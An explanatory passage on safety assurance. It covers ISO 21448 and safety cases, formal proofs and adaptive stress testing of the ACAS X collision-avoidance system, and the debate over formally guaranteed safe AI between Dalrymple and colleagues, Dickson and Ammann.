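- ISO 21448 covers road vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken, for instance because a camera misses a pedestrian in low sun. It asks developers to search for unknown hazardous situations and to reduce the risk from known ones.

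None of the three makes an assumption true. A safety case can also present a weak argument in a respectable format, particularly when its author wants the product approved. But it lists every assumption, so an independent reviewer can ask for the evidence behind each one.

### A proof that found errors in tested software

Proof and testing have both been applied to the software of ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed. The systems warn pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tell them to climb or descend. Their advice comes from large tables that a program computed in advance by optimising over a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, much as reinforcement learning optimises a policy.

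In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to determine when such advice is safe. They counted two aircraft as too close if they came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their basic model assumes that the other aircraft keeps a constant course and vertical speed, and that the pilot follows the advice after a limited delay, accelerating at or above a stated minimum rate.

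In one example, two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and the system advises one pilot to climb at 7.6 m/s. The pilot reacts after 5 seconds and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity. The aircraft takes another 5.6 seconds to gain 30 m, so the advice is safe only if it comes at least 10.6 seconds before the two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. The proof uses symbols in place of these numbers, so it covers all such combinations of height, speed and delay.

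Jeannin and colleagues then compared these conditions with the advice in a version of the real tables and found concrete cases, which developers can examine, where the advice conflicted with the safety theorem. A conflict doesn't always lead to a collision, because the system can change its advice a few seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore also studied advice that is not yet sufficient but leaves enough time for a correction, a property close to recursive feasibility.

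In 2015, Lee and colleagues searched for failures of ACAS X in simulation using adaptive stress testing, in which a learning algorithm controls the disturbances and looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near-collision. The proof covers every state of a simple model, and the search complements it by covering a small number of runs in a more detailed one, which includes pilots who respond late and aircraft that change course.

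### Can the method extend to AI systems in general?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much wider use of formal guarantees. Their design has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. A safety filter with a proof is a small example, in which the equations of motion are the world model, the safe set is the specification, and the theorem provides the proof.

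They argue that testing alone can't support high confidence in very capable systems, because no set of tests covers every situation such a system may meet or create. The guarantees they propose may be probabilistic, and the world model may include uncertainty about its own accuracy.

Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols, not the physical world, and that the most serious AI threats involve systems too complex to model accurately, such as human bodies and societies. Even a good model would need detailed measurements of the initial state, which are rarely available. He therefore expects no strong guarantees about physical outcomes in the near term, even if AI systems help write the proofs.

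Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied in 2025 that a useful model doesn't have to be complete. It can be deliberately pessimistic where knowledge is lacking, and the first applications can be narrow ones for which good models exist.

The filters in earlier sections support both sides. A pessimistic bound on braking or speed gives valid guarantees about real machines without an exact model, as Ammann suggests. But the same technique forced the car on a city street to slow down for almost every pedestrian on the pavement. The model of Xu and colleagues describes a car with five variables: two for position and one each for heading, speed and steering angle. It doesn't include pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. A specification such as "no serious harm to people" has no comparable list of variables.

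Dickson's objection also applies in part to testing. The 3/n bound holds only if future situations come from the same source as the tests, which is also an assumption about the physical world. Relying on tests without a proof avoids assuming the equations of motion but still requires this assumption, usually with no monitor to check it.
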